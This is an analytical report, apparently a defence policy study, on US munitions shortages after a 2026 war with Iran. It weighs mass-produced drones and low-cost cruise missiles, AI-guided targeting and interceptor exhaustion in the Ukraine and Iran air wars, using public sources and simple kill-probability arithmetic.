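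The $50 billion would be a one-time sum, and Hegseth wants Congress to provide it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats it as separate from the $53.6 billion for drones and related programmes in the 2027 budget request, and points out that the $50 billion may not all go to drones. Only $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion is for buying uncrewed systems, while $14.4 billion is for defence against them and $13.5 billion is for supplying forces under attack. Bloomberg warned in October that drone funding might be at risk if Democrats won either house of Congress, and they won both in November.

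### Ten thousand cruise missiles

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements with four companies for cruise missiles that fit inside shipping containers. It hopes to buy more than 10,000 in three years, starting in 2027. TWZ's *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan* (2026) reports that Anduril promised at least 1,000 a year and Leidos 3,000 in total. That leaves about 4,000 for the other two firms, CoAspire and Zone 5. The agreements fix unit costs through 2029, but the announcement did not disclose them. Reuters' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles* (2026) describes the 10,000 as missiles the Pentagon could "potentially" acquire.

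The plan called only for test missiles in 2026, starting in June. Anduril expects to deliver its first production batch in early 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon signs deals with industry to rapidly field 10,000 low-cost missiles* (2026). The other designs are newer. Leidos started work on its missile only in December 2025, and CoAspire had not begun flight-testing its missile as of May 2026.

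In July the Air Force reached similar agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 for missiles launched from aircraft. It wants to buy up to 8,000 a year. These agreements were not orders either, according to *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026). The missiles must first pass their tests, and Congress must approve the purchases. The 2027 budget request includes $355 million for the first 1,000, or $355,000 each. The Air Force's goal is $218,000 each. Of the $355 million, $300 million depends on reconciliation.

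The Pentagon also wants more than 12,000 of a faster missile, the hypersonic Blackbeard, over five years. In June it ordered 50 prototypes for $23.4 million, or $468,000 each.

| Weapon | Target | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, first round | 30,000 | 22,320 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 |
| FPV drones, second round | about 60,000 | 22,000 from the top two firms | |
| Long-range one-way drones for Central Command | | | over 1,300 in 2026 |
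| Container-launched cruise missiles | over 10,000 by end of 2029 | test missiles | production missiles from 2027 |
| Air-launched low-cost cruise missiles | nearly 28,000 in five years | none under the July agreements | from 2027 |
| Blackbeard | over 12,000 in five years | 50 prototypes in June 2026 | |

If Anduril keeps to its schedule, its first missiles will arrive within about a year of the agreement. CSIS contrasts this with the Tomahawk, which takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The contrast is somewhat unfair to the Tomahawk, because it compares a company's promise for a new product with the Pentagon's schedule for one in production for decades. The first round of Drone Dominance gives some reason to be cautious about new suppliers' promises.

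### What slows the factories down

An FPV drone is a simple machine, but one missing part can delay its delivery. Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of sensors, electric motors, batteries, chips, navigation systems and motor speed controllers. Chinese factories make all these parts cheaply and in huge numbers, but American law bars the military from using Chinese components in its drones.

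Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine pilot, told Bloomberg that the United States would have to make a million drones a month in a major war. If they were all quadcopters, which need four motors each, that would take four million motors a month. Small electric motors need strong permanent magnets, usually made with rare-earth metals. China dominates the supply and restricted exports in April and October 2025. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* describes American and allied efforts to build a separate supply as still at an early stage.

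Officials knew about the parts shortage when they designed Drone Dominance. They hoped that large orders would lead American firms to start making the components, so a slow first round does not mean that the plan has failed, though it does mean that drone assembly is growing faster than American production of parts. A new motor factory will also need customers after the programme ends, and it will have to compete with Chinese factories that sell worldwide.

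AI guidance adds to the parts list. A drone that recognises its own target needs a processor and a good enough camera, and chips and sensors are already scarce. These parts may add only a few hundred dollars to the cost of each drone, but shortages could still limit how many can be built.

Attack drones also need warheads, which are supplied separately. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) describes a list of approved suppliers, from the large contractor Northrop Grumman to several startups, whose warheads should fit any drone. If each warhead weighs two kilograms, a million drones a month would need 2,000 tonnes of warheads a month, and the United States still makes no TNT.

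Cheap cruise missiles have different bottlenecks. They use small jet engines, so they avoid much of the competition for the large rocket motors that limit production of Patriot and other missiles. But the Air Force and container programmes together could require more than 11,000 of these engines a year. Ground-launched missiles also generally need a small rocket to reach flying speed.

The schedules leave barely enough time for testing. The second drone round alone involved 1,858 flights with 23 models. The container-launched missiles have to go through trials in 2026 and early 2027 if the Pentagon is to buy them in 2027. The Pentagon could skip some testing in an emergency, but it might then stockpile weapons that do not work.

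The weapons also need crews. One FPV strike takes three to six people, as an earlier section noted. If a crew of four could launch ten drones a day, firing a million a month would take more than 13,000 trained people at the front, before any losses. AI guidance could reduce the skill needed for the last part of the flight, which is the hardest to fly by hand, and might allow smaller crews. Commanders also have to learn what a new weapon can do before they will rely on it, and CSIS counts gaining their trust as one of the obstacles to turning production into combat power.

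### Why drones store badly

Apart from its battery, a drone may last as long in storage as a missile, but it can become obsolete much sooner. Once an enemy learns to jam the radio frequencies that a model uses, every stored drone of that model is vulnerable. Engineers respond with new radios, fibre-optic cables or onboard guidance, and the enemy adapts again. In Ukraine this cycle can take only months.

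Drones also improve quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 km. About six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 km. Some of that gain probably comes from a stronger field, since companies had to pass a trial to enter. Even so, the Pentagon placed its first large order just before much better drones came on the market.

If a design stays useful for L months and a factory makes P drones a month, the useful stock can never exceed

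P × L.

Suppose the Pentagon buys 200,000 drones at a steady rate over two years, or about 8,300 a month, and each design stays useful for six months. At any time it would have only about 50,000 up-to-date drones. The rest would need new parts or would have to be used against easier targets.

This is why a factory that can change its design and expand quickly may be worth more than a large stockpile. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* applies this idea to munitions in general, and proposes judging a country's ability to sustain a war by how fast it can build weapons and repair damaged ones, how many suppliers can withstand a disruption, and how much its allies can contribute. An enemy who counts only stored missiles could underestimate a country that does well on these measures.

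But a factory can't help in the first weeks of a war unless it is already running. An army that uses 50,000 drones a month and needs four months to reach that rate of production might need as many as 200,000 in storage to cover the gap. In the Heritage simulation described earlier, American forces run out of key munitions in about 25 days. Weapons made after the fighting started in a war like that would also have to cross the Pacific. Ukraine, by contrast, has had years to build up its drone industry and has a short supply route to the front.

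The case for building production capacity instead of stockpiles is also weaker for cruise missiles than for FPV drones. A missile that navigates itself does not need a constant radio link, so jamming that link will not make it obsolete. This is partly true of AI-guided drones too, though an enemy may learn to fool their software with decoys or camouflage. Manufacturers can also make the parts most likely to age easy to replace. Leidos, for example, says its missile's modular airframe allows rapid upgrades. A sensible reserve might consist of finished missiles, drone bodies without radios, and a large supply of motors, magnets and batteries that fit more than one design.

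### Is there a shortcut?

Optimists point to how much has changed in a year. In his office's *Chairman Wicker Praises Agreements to Rapidly Expand Affordable, Mass-Produced Strike Weapons*, Senator Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, sees the May agreements as a sign of what more spending could achieve. The companies have accepted fixed prices, and the Pentagon says many of them can expand without government investment. CSIS expects cheap weapons to arrive in quantity before most of the expensive ones, with large deliveries over the next 18 to 24 months. In *America's Arsenal Problem*, Taylor-Kale wants the Pentagon to add cheap AI-enabled weapons to its existing arsenal, alongside investment in factories, workers and cooperation with allies.

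The experts consulted for *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) do not expect cheap weapons to solve the shortage left by the Iran war any time soon. One reason is money. Framework agreements do not oblige Congress to pay, and *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls even the greatly enlarged 2027 request necessary but insufficient. Planning is also a problem. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need. Without such a plan, it is hard to tell whether 200,000 small drones would be too many or too few.

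Others doubt that the cheap weapons are the right ones. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* welcomes the 10,000 cruise missiles but warns against a strategy built around drones, because they are less useful at long range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* adds that the low-cost munitions already in stock need ships or aircraft that can survive long enough to launch them. Missiles in shipping containers could get round part of this problem, since an enemy would struggle to pick out the launchers among ordinary cargo. FPV drones would not, because their 15 km range is useful in eastern Ukraine but too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

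Optimists and sceptics disagree less when each weapon and date is considered separately. The Air Force plans to request 1,000 cheap air-launched cruise missiles for 2027 and more than 5,000 for 2028. The JASSM stock should have recovered by then, but the Tomahawk stock probably won't recover until late 2030. The cheap missiles could help fill that gap of two or three years if they pass their tests, Congress pays for them and they can destroy enough of the Tomahawk's targets. They would not directly ease the Patriot and THAAD shortages, which are the most severe. FPV drones are arriving sooner, but they can replace only artillery shells and short-range missiles, not the long-range weapons that the United States used up in Iran.

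## How many cheap weapons does it take to replace an expensive missile?

One Tomahawk costs about as much as 47 LUCAS drones. Whether 47 drones can replace a Tomahawk depends on how many reach the target and how much damage their small warheads do to it. A few might be enough against an exposed radar, but even a thousand would not be enough against a deep bunker.

### The chance that one weapon works

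A weapon has to reach the target area, get past the defences, hit the target and do enough damage to it. Multiplying the chances of these four steps gives p, the chance that a single weapon does the whole job. In an invented example, 80 percent of an army's drones reach the area, half of those get past the defences, 30 percent of the survivors hit, and half of the hits put the target out of action:

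p = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06.

If the army fires n drones, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance P that at least one succeeds, it needs

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

drones, rounded up. For a 90 percent chance with these drones, n is 38.

| Chance that one weapon works (p) | Weapons needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
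| 0.8 | 2 |

Improving a bad weapon reduces the number needed far more than improving a good one. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 saves 15 weapons per target, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only two. A low chance of success at a single step can also greatly increase the number needed. If the warhead in the example were so small that only one hit in 20 disabled the target, the army would need 383 drones instead of 38.

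An army that can watch each strike and stop after the first success will use fewer weapons, 1/p on average, or ten when p is 0.1. FPV crews can often do this, but a crew launching drones that take hours to arrive usually has to send all 22 at once.

Cheap weapons can fail often and still match expensive missiles if enough are fired. Two Tomahawks that each work 80 percent of the time would cost $5.2 million and give a 96 percent chance that at least one works. The same money buys 94 LUCAS drones, which would give the same chance if only one drone in 30 worked.

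The formula assumes that the shots are independent, but real shots often aren't. If the coordinates are wrong or the enemy has a new jammer, every drone in the batch may fail together. If the risk of that is 20 percent, the chance of success can't exceed 80 percent, however many drones are fired. But firing more weapons at once can also help more than the formula predicts, because defenders can stop only so many at a time. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, applies equations that the naval analyst Wayne Hughes devised for missile salvos. In their simplest form, the defence stops a fixed number of attackers and the rest get through. A defence that can stop 20 would let through 5 from a salvo of 25 and 30 from a salvo of 50.

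### What AI guidance adds

Jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to Euromaidan Press's (2025) summary of a Forbes article by Hambling.

AI guidance helps because, once the software has locked on to a target, the drone can finish the attack even if jamming or a hill cuts the pilot's link. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes a Ukrainian module called the TFL-1 that takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres. For other systems, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average lock-on distance in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says of an attack on what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away, "Without the additional guidance,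 we simply could not hit it."

The published hit rates all point the same way, but none comes from a careful test.

| Reported by | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% | a Ukrainian official in 2024; the 80% was a prediction |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers |
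| Euromaidan Press | | 80% | developers' claim |
| UAS Vision | | 100% | ten trial launches of the TFL-1 |

The CSIS figures are the best of these because they cover both cases and draw on dozens of interviews. But some of the people interviewed make the systems, and CSIS did not compare crews attacking the same targets with and without the software. CSIS also says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, while the midpoints of its own ranges, 15 and 75 percent, imply a fivefold gain. The perfect score in UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* is weak evidence, because a drone that hits 80 percent of the time would score ten out of ten in about one trial in nine.

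The software saves more drones for crews that hit less often without it. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, the number of drones needed for a 90 percent chance of a hit falls from 15 to 2. For a crew whose hit rate rises from 40 to 80 percent, it falls only from 5 to 2. New pilots and units under heavy jamming therefore gain the most. Training is also shorter, and CSIS reports that a soldier can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

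Reports from the front are less favorable than the developers' claims. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit told Hambling that his tests had given mixed results, and Hambling's article concluded that human pilots were still better. CSIS found that bad weather can disable the sensors and that the software struggles to follow fast or camouflaged targets, but also that it can see through decoys and camouflage that fool a person. Both findings can be true because enemies change their disguises, and the software then needs new training images. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly describes drones in general as able to do what their makers have trained them to do but poor at adapting to unfamiliar conditions. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said that AI is in use "virtually everywhere" but can make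 mistakes, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

Most of these reports are from 2025 or earlier, and the technology has spread quickly since then. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem. Axe gives no hit rate, but armies tend to abandon equipment that doesn't work, so the spread is decent evidence that the software helps.

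The FPV figures don't apply to long-range drones like LUCAS. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link to a pilot, though jamming can still disrupt its satellite navigation. AI guidance helps these drones most when the target moves or when satellite navigation fails near the end of the flight, but it can't make any drone's warhead bigger.

### Which targets can a small warhead destroy?

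The model from which LUCAS derives carries 40 pounds, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). Twenty-five such drones together carry the weight of one Tomahawk warhead for about half the price. But the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so the Tomahawk's blast reaches about three times as far as one drone's. Together, the 25 small blasts cover about three times the area of the big one. That helps against soft targets scattered over an airfield, but the small blasts are still weak against thick concrete.

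The case for cheap drones is strongest when the targets are vehicles. Hambling reports that small drones destroy about twice as much enemy equipment in Ukraine as all other weapons combined. At short range they replace artillery shells, as the previous section noted. But the fixed-wing drones Axe describes have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the disputed zone. The US Army's older ATACMS missile reaches about 180 miles, so these drones can do some of an expensive missile's work.

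Drones are less effective against troops who have dug in. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs) that the main threat to Ukraine's fortified positions is Russian glide bombs weighing 500 to 3,000 kg, which can demolish deep shelters that small drones barely damage.

A small explosion in the antenna can disable a radar. Iranian drones destroyed American radar systems in the 2026 war even though defenders shot down most of the drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* adds that Iran damaged at least one of the radars that guide THAAD interceptors. A THAAD battery can't work properly without its radar, so one hit can sideline a full load of 48 interceptors worth about $740 million.

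Aircraft parked in the open are also easy to damage. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several Russian bombers with small drones that it had smuggled close to their bases in trucks. Concrete shelters make aircraft much harder to hit. China has built more than 400 aircraft shelters in the past decade, while the United States has added 22 in the Indo-Pacific, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*. Most of the Chinese shelters are near the coast and the Taiwan Strait, where cheap American weapons would have the best chance of arriving. Cheap drones therefore probably favour China in attacks on parked aircraft.

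Ships are harder targets, but for them there is at least a worked estimate. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a CNAS study, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) calculate that a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles could damage about ten Chinese ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three, or about one ship for every 40 drones. At the price of a LUCAS drone, that is $2.2 million per ship, not much less than the $3 million that CSIS gives for one LRASM anti-ship missile. The LRASM may also miss, but it carries a far larger warhead.

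A drone's warhead of 50 to 100 kg probably wouldn't sink a ship, but Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that it could damage radars and radios and so force the ship to turn back for repairs. Losing transports for several days during the first wave would seriously harm an invasion. Explosive drone boats are more likely to sink a warship, since they carry at least 180 kg and strike at the waterline. Small landing craft, which have only guns and shoulder-fired missiles for defence, are much easier targets, and Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest attacking them with groups of 15 to 20 drones.

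An accurate weapon can still be too small to destroy a bridge. In 2022 Ukrainian rockets with 200-pound warheads repeatedly hit the Antonivskyi bridge near Kherson. They made holes in the road and closed it to heavy traffic, but the bridge stood until the Russians blew up part of it as they retreated. A LUCAS drone's warhead is a fifth that size. Cheap drones might close a bridge for a while and harass the repair crews, but collapsing a span takes a heavier weapon.

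Hardened bunkers are too strong for cheap drones. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, which favours using drones to put pressure on China's nuclear forces, concedes that drones are unlikely to destroy a hardened silo. More accurate guidance might get a drone through an open door or into an air vent, but a defender can close the door and shield the vent. A Tomahawk isn't much use against a very deep bunker either. Destroying one takes heavy bombs, which an aircraft has to carry most of the way to the target.

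### How far is too far?

Small drones work in Ukraine partly because the two armies are so close. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. Okinawa is about 400 miles away, but Chinese missiles can easily reach it, and Japan would have to let the United States fight from there.

| Weapon | Warhead | Range | Speed | Time to fly 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
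| FPV drone | 4–5 lb | about 12 miles | | out of range |
| LUCAS | 40 lb | 500 miles | about 110 mph, if it matches the Shahed | 4.5 hours |
| Geran-3, a jet-powered Shahed | | 1,530 miles | 340–370 mph | 1.4 hours |
| Tomahawk | 1,000 lb | over 1,150 miles | about 550 mph | under an hour |

The Geran-3 figures come from CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. They show that a Shahed-type drone can be fast, but a jet engine raises its price.

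Slow weapons suit targets that stay put. While a LUCAS flies 500 miles, a ship moving at 20 knots can travel about 100 miles, and a mobile missile launcher can fire and hide. To hit either one, the drone would need updated directions over a radio link, which the enemy may jam, or the fuel and software to search for the target itself.

FPV drones can't fly these distances, but Taiwan's own troops could use them on its beaches, and Bronk thinks Taiwan would benefit from hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. A larger aircraft could also carry small drones closer. In *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, Keating cites a test in which an MQ-9 Reaper launched a small attack drone in flight. But a Reaper is large and slow, so China's air defences could probably shoot it down.

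Keating, a US Navy lieutenant, believes that drones for the Pacific need ranges of nearly 2,000 nautical miles, or at least 100 if American forces can use bases near the fighting. He considers the LUCAS drone one of the most promising options because he puts its range at about 1,500 nautical miles, just enough to reach Taiwan from Guam in a straight line. CSIS and Military Times put its range at only about 500 miles. If they are right, a LUCAS launched from Guam would run out of fuel less than a third of the way to Taiwan. A reader commented under Keating's article that a drone with enough fuel for 2,000 nautical miles would also have to give up much of its already small warhead.

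Bronk expects one-way drones with the range and performance for a Pacific war to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which would remove much of their advantage. At $300,000 each, the price of two Tomahawks would buy only 17 drones, and about one in six would have to work to match the two missiles, compared with one in 30 for LUCAS. He points out that the United States already has cruise missiles and decoys for these jobs, but too few of them. The low-cost cruise missiles described in the previous section partly answer his objection. A Barracuda-500M could carry a 100-pound warhead to the Taiwan Strait from Okinawa or the northern Philippines. It would be a reasonable replacement for a Tomahawk against a radar, but a poor one against a bridge.

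Keating and Bronk disagree less than their titles suggest. Keating wants drones to fly alongside expensive missiles, so that defenders waste interceptors on the drones while the missiles attack the important targets. Bronk accepts that one-way drones and decoys could play a vital part in such attacks. They differ mainly over money, because Keating thinks a long war will favour the side that can afford to keep firing, while Bronk fears that spending on drones will take money from the aircraft, ships and missiles that would decide the first weeks.

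### What LUCAS did in Iran

The war with Iran should have been the best test of cheap American drones so far, but the US military has not disclosed how many it fired, how many arrived or what they damaged. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the war, said that his forces had launched "countless" one-way attack drones, and his command declined to give Aerospace America any details. Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone* reports that the early strikes were mainly on fixed targets such as command posts, air defences and missile launch sites.

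*LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral* (Altman, 2026) quotes Cooper calling the drone "indispensable". When asked what kinds of targets it had hit, he answered, "Good ones." This is weak evidence, because his own command had introduced the drone three months earlier and he had good reason to praise it. But the military kept using such drones. In July it sent LUCAS-type drones against Iran along with explosive drone boats, which it had never used in combat before, according to CNN's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US uses one‑way attack sea drones against Iran for first time* reports that the targets included air defences, radars and boats, all of which are soft enough for a small warhead.

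Some of the drones failed. Altman describes a video said to show a LUCAS lying almost intact in Iraq. Iran says it shot one down in July and another over the port of Bandar Abbas in October, and it published a photograph of what it said was the second drone's wreckage. The United States had not confirmed the October loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026) appeared. Estimating the success rate from the two claimed losses would require knowing how many drones were launched.

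The number of drones delivered puts a rough upper limit on what they could have achieved. Central Command received just over 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026, many of them probably after the April ceasefire. Even if it had fired them all in the first 39 days and each had destroyed a separate target, they would have accounted for about a tenth of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck. The true share must be much smaller, so LUCAS may have saved some Tomahawks but can't have saved very many. We can't determine its p from the war.

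### How many drones would a war with China take?

CSIS's study of a war with China estimates that the United States and Taiwan need to produce "hundreds of thousands" of small, expendable drones and similar craft, counting short-range drones, decoys and long-range attack drones together. It bases this partly on the war in Ukraine, where each side has used hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

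Ukraine is a questionable guide because its drones mostly attack soldiers and vehicles along a front more than 600 miles long, while the fighting over Taiwan would begin at sea and in the air. Another way to estimate the need is to multiply the number of targets by the weapons each one takes. China has more than 140 major warships. If 100 long-range drones damage two or three ships, as Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate, damaging 140 would take about 5,600 drones. A war plan would need more, because some drones would hit ships that had already been hit, others would hit decoys or fishing boats, and China would destroy some before launch. The estimate also leaves out transports and landing craft. But even several times as many drones would number in the tens of thousands, the scale that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose for Taiwan.

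The two estimates are compatible if most of CSIS's drones are small ones for use on or near Taiwan's beaches. The Pentagon's goal of 200,000 small drones by the end of 2027 would come close to the CSIS figure, but to replace missiles, almost all of them would need to be in Taiwan before the war started, with trained people to fly them.

CSIS itself says drones are not sufficient. Its review of wargames found that the United States could fire hundreds of LRASMs and thousands of long-range JASSMs in the first week of a war. Drones could hit some of the missiles' targets, especially radars and landing craft, but bombers would still need long-range missiles to attack from outside China's air defences.

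### Finding targets faster

So far, the number of targets has stayed fixed. AI targeting changes it. If an army attacks T targets a day and each takes n weapons, its daily use is

E = T × n.

Suppose AI guidance raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, so that n falls from 22 to 7. An army attacking 10 targets a day would then use 70 drones a day instead of 220. If AI targeting software also found three times as many targets and the army attacked them all, it would use 210 a day. The army would destroy three times as many targets, which might shorten the war, but its stock would run out nearly as soon as it would without AI.

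Economists call a similar effect Jevons's paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies the idea to drones. The paradox doesn't always hold, because an army fires more only if it has more targets worth hitting and commanders who want to hit them.

The war in Gaza had both. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in one day, half of which Israel attacked. In the first 35 days of the war that began that October, the Israeli military said it struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it had struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in about 50 days, or roughly 110 a day. The software doesn't account for all of this fourfold increase,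 since Israel's government had decided on a much larger war after the Hamas attack of 7 October. But without a faster way to find targets, the air force might have run out of them long before it ran out of bombs.

In Iran, US forces hit about 2,000 targets with about 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours, Cooper said in a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post. That is about 480 targets a day, compared with an average of about 330 over the whole 39 days. Cooper's figures don't separate the targets found by software such as Maven from those analysts had listed before the war. A carefully planned opening attack would have been fast even without such software.

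Even so, cheap weapons could run out quickly at this pace. US forces used about one munition per target. If they had assigned half of those 2,000 targets to drones that each had a 30 percent chance of success, they would have needed 7,000 drones in four days to have a 90 percent chance of success against each target. That is more than five times the number Central Command received in a year.

Timing matters as well as speed. A target that software finds on day two, with enemy air defences still intact, may require a Tomahawk, while the same target on day 20 may require only a JDAM. Commanders can wait to strike a warehouse, but not a missile launcher that is about to fire.

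Faster targeting could also save munitions by destroying launchers before they fire missiles that Patriot and THAAD would have to stop. Iran's launches fell steeply early on, partly because American and Israeli strikes destroyed launchers or cut crews off from them. If AI targeting contributed to that decline, it used up strike weapons faster but spared some interceptors, which are harder to replace.

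## Do cheap attack drones use up the defender's interceptors?

Cheap attack drones do use up the defender's interceptors, unless the defender has a cheap way to shoot them down. A drone that never reaches its target still helps the attacker if the defender fired a scarce missile at it. Mass-producing drones can therefore ease one side's shortage of strike weapons while worsening the other side's shortage of interceptors.

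### Money and rounds

The cost exchange compares the price of an attack with the price of stopping it. In December 2023 the Pentagon was worried about firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones, according to a Politico article cited in FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025). Those missiles cost 1,000 times as much as the drones. A Geran-2 drone costs more, about $35,000 according to a CSIS estimate used in Black's *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), but a Patriot interceptor still costs about 110 times as much.

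These ratios leave out the value of whatever the interceptor protects. A Patriot that saves a THAAD radar or a block of flats is good value at $3.9 million. The ratios also don't show which side will run out first, which requires counting rounds instead of dollars. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones costing $100,000 each, and a defender has 100 interceptors costing $50,000 each. Every interception costs the attacker twice as much as the defender. But after 100 interceptions, the defender has no interceptors left and the attacker still has 900 drones.

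In a short war, the number of interceptors a defender has matters more than their cost, because new ones take years to build. The US Navy fired about 200 interceptors in the Red Sea. At $2 million each, they cost about $400 million, which the Pentagon could easily afford, but replacing them was harder. Cost matters more in a war that lasts for years, because it limits how many weapons each side can keep building.

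Even a small share of a large raid can empty a Patriot stock. If an attacker sends 500 drones a night and the defender leaves 2 percent of them to Patriots, at one round each, the defender uses

500 × 0.02 × 1 = 10 rounds a night,

or 300 a month. The United States receives only about 325 new Patriots a year. The month's 15,000 drones would cost the attacker $525 million, and the 300 Patriots would cost the defender $1.17 billion, even though cheaper weapons dealt with the other 98 percent of the drones.

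Russia has not kept up 500 drones a night. In May 2026, one of its busiest months, it launched about 7,500 long-range drones, or 242 a night. Firing a Patriot at the same 2 percent of them would use 150 Patriots. But Ukraine was receiving only 12 a month that autumn, President Zelensky said in an interview cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). At November's rate of attack, Ukraine could have fired a Patriot at only one drone in 535, which would have left none for other targets.

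### Russia's raids on Ukraine

Russia sent more than 600 drones and more than 50 missiles in a single night two to four times a month in mid-2026, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026). Welsch compiles the Monitor with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. In November, the nightly number of drones ranged from 96 to 707, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026).

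| Month | Long-range drones launched | Drones stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 87% | |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | about 90% | |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | 91.5% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 41% |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | 28% |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | about 8% (September to November) |

The November ballistic figure rests partly on an outside estimate of Russian launches. Nearly everything else in the table comes originally from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in appearing both effective and short of weapons when it asks for more. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) warns that Ukrainian agencies are also fighting an information war, but notes that photographs of wreckage and videos of interceptions support the general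 picture.

The share of drones that Ukraine stopped rose through the spring, even as the raids grew. Ukraine stopped at least 89 percent on each of the four nights in February when Russia sent about 400 drones, compared with an average of 87 percent for the month, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). The salvo equations in the previous section would predict lower rates for larger raids if every place had the same defences. The rates were probably higher because Russia aims many of its biggest raids at Kyiv, which Ukraine defends best.

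Many of the drones are decoys. They made up 38 percent of the total in December 2025, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The Gerbera looks like a Geran-2 but is made of cheap materials, and Black argues that Russia uses it to make Ukraine exhaust costly defences. A defender that can't tell decoys from attack drones wastes about 38 percent of its rounds, or 114 of the 300 Patriots in the example above.

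Decoys also inflate the interception rate. Of the 5,131 drones in December, about 3,180 were real attack drones, and 987 drones got through. If all 987 were attack drones, Ukraine stopped 69 percent of the attack drones, compared with 81 percent of all drones. The true rate for attack drones is between these two figures, because some of the drones that got through must have been decoys.

Patriots made few of these kills. Bronk writes in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) that mobile teams with machine guns, anti-aircraft cannon, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones now account for most of the Gerans and Gerberas that Ukraine shoots down. F-16 fighters had destroyed well over 2,500 by the summer of 2026. The analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that Ukraine first relied on expensive systems such as Patriot against Shaheds, but lacked the money and missiles to continue, so it turned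 to older weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun.

### Iran's raids in 2026

Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the April ceasefire, according to The Washington Institute, an American think tank. They fired 85 to 90 percent of the drones in the first two or three weeks. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced about half, along with hundreds of missiles.

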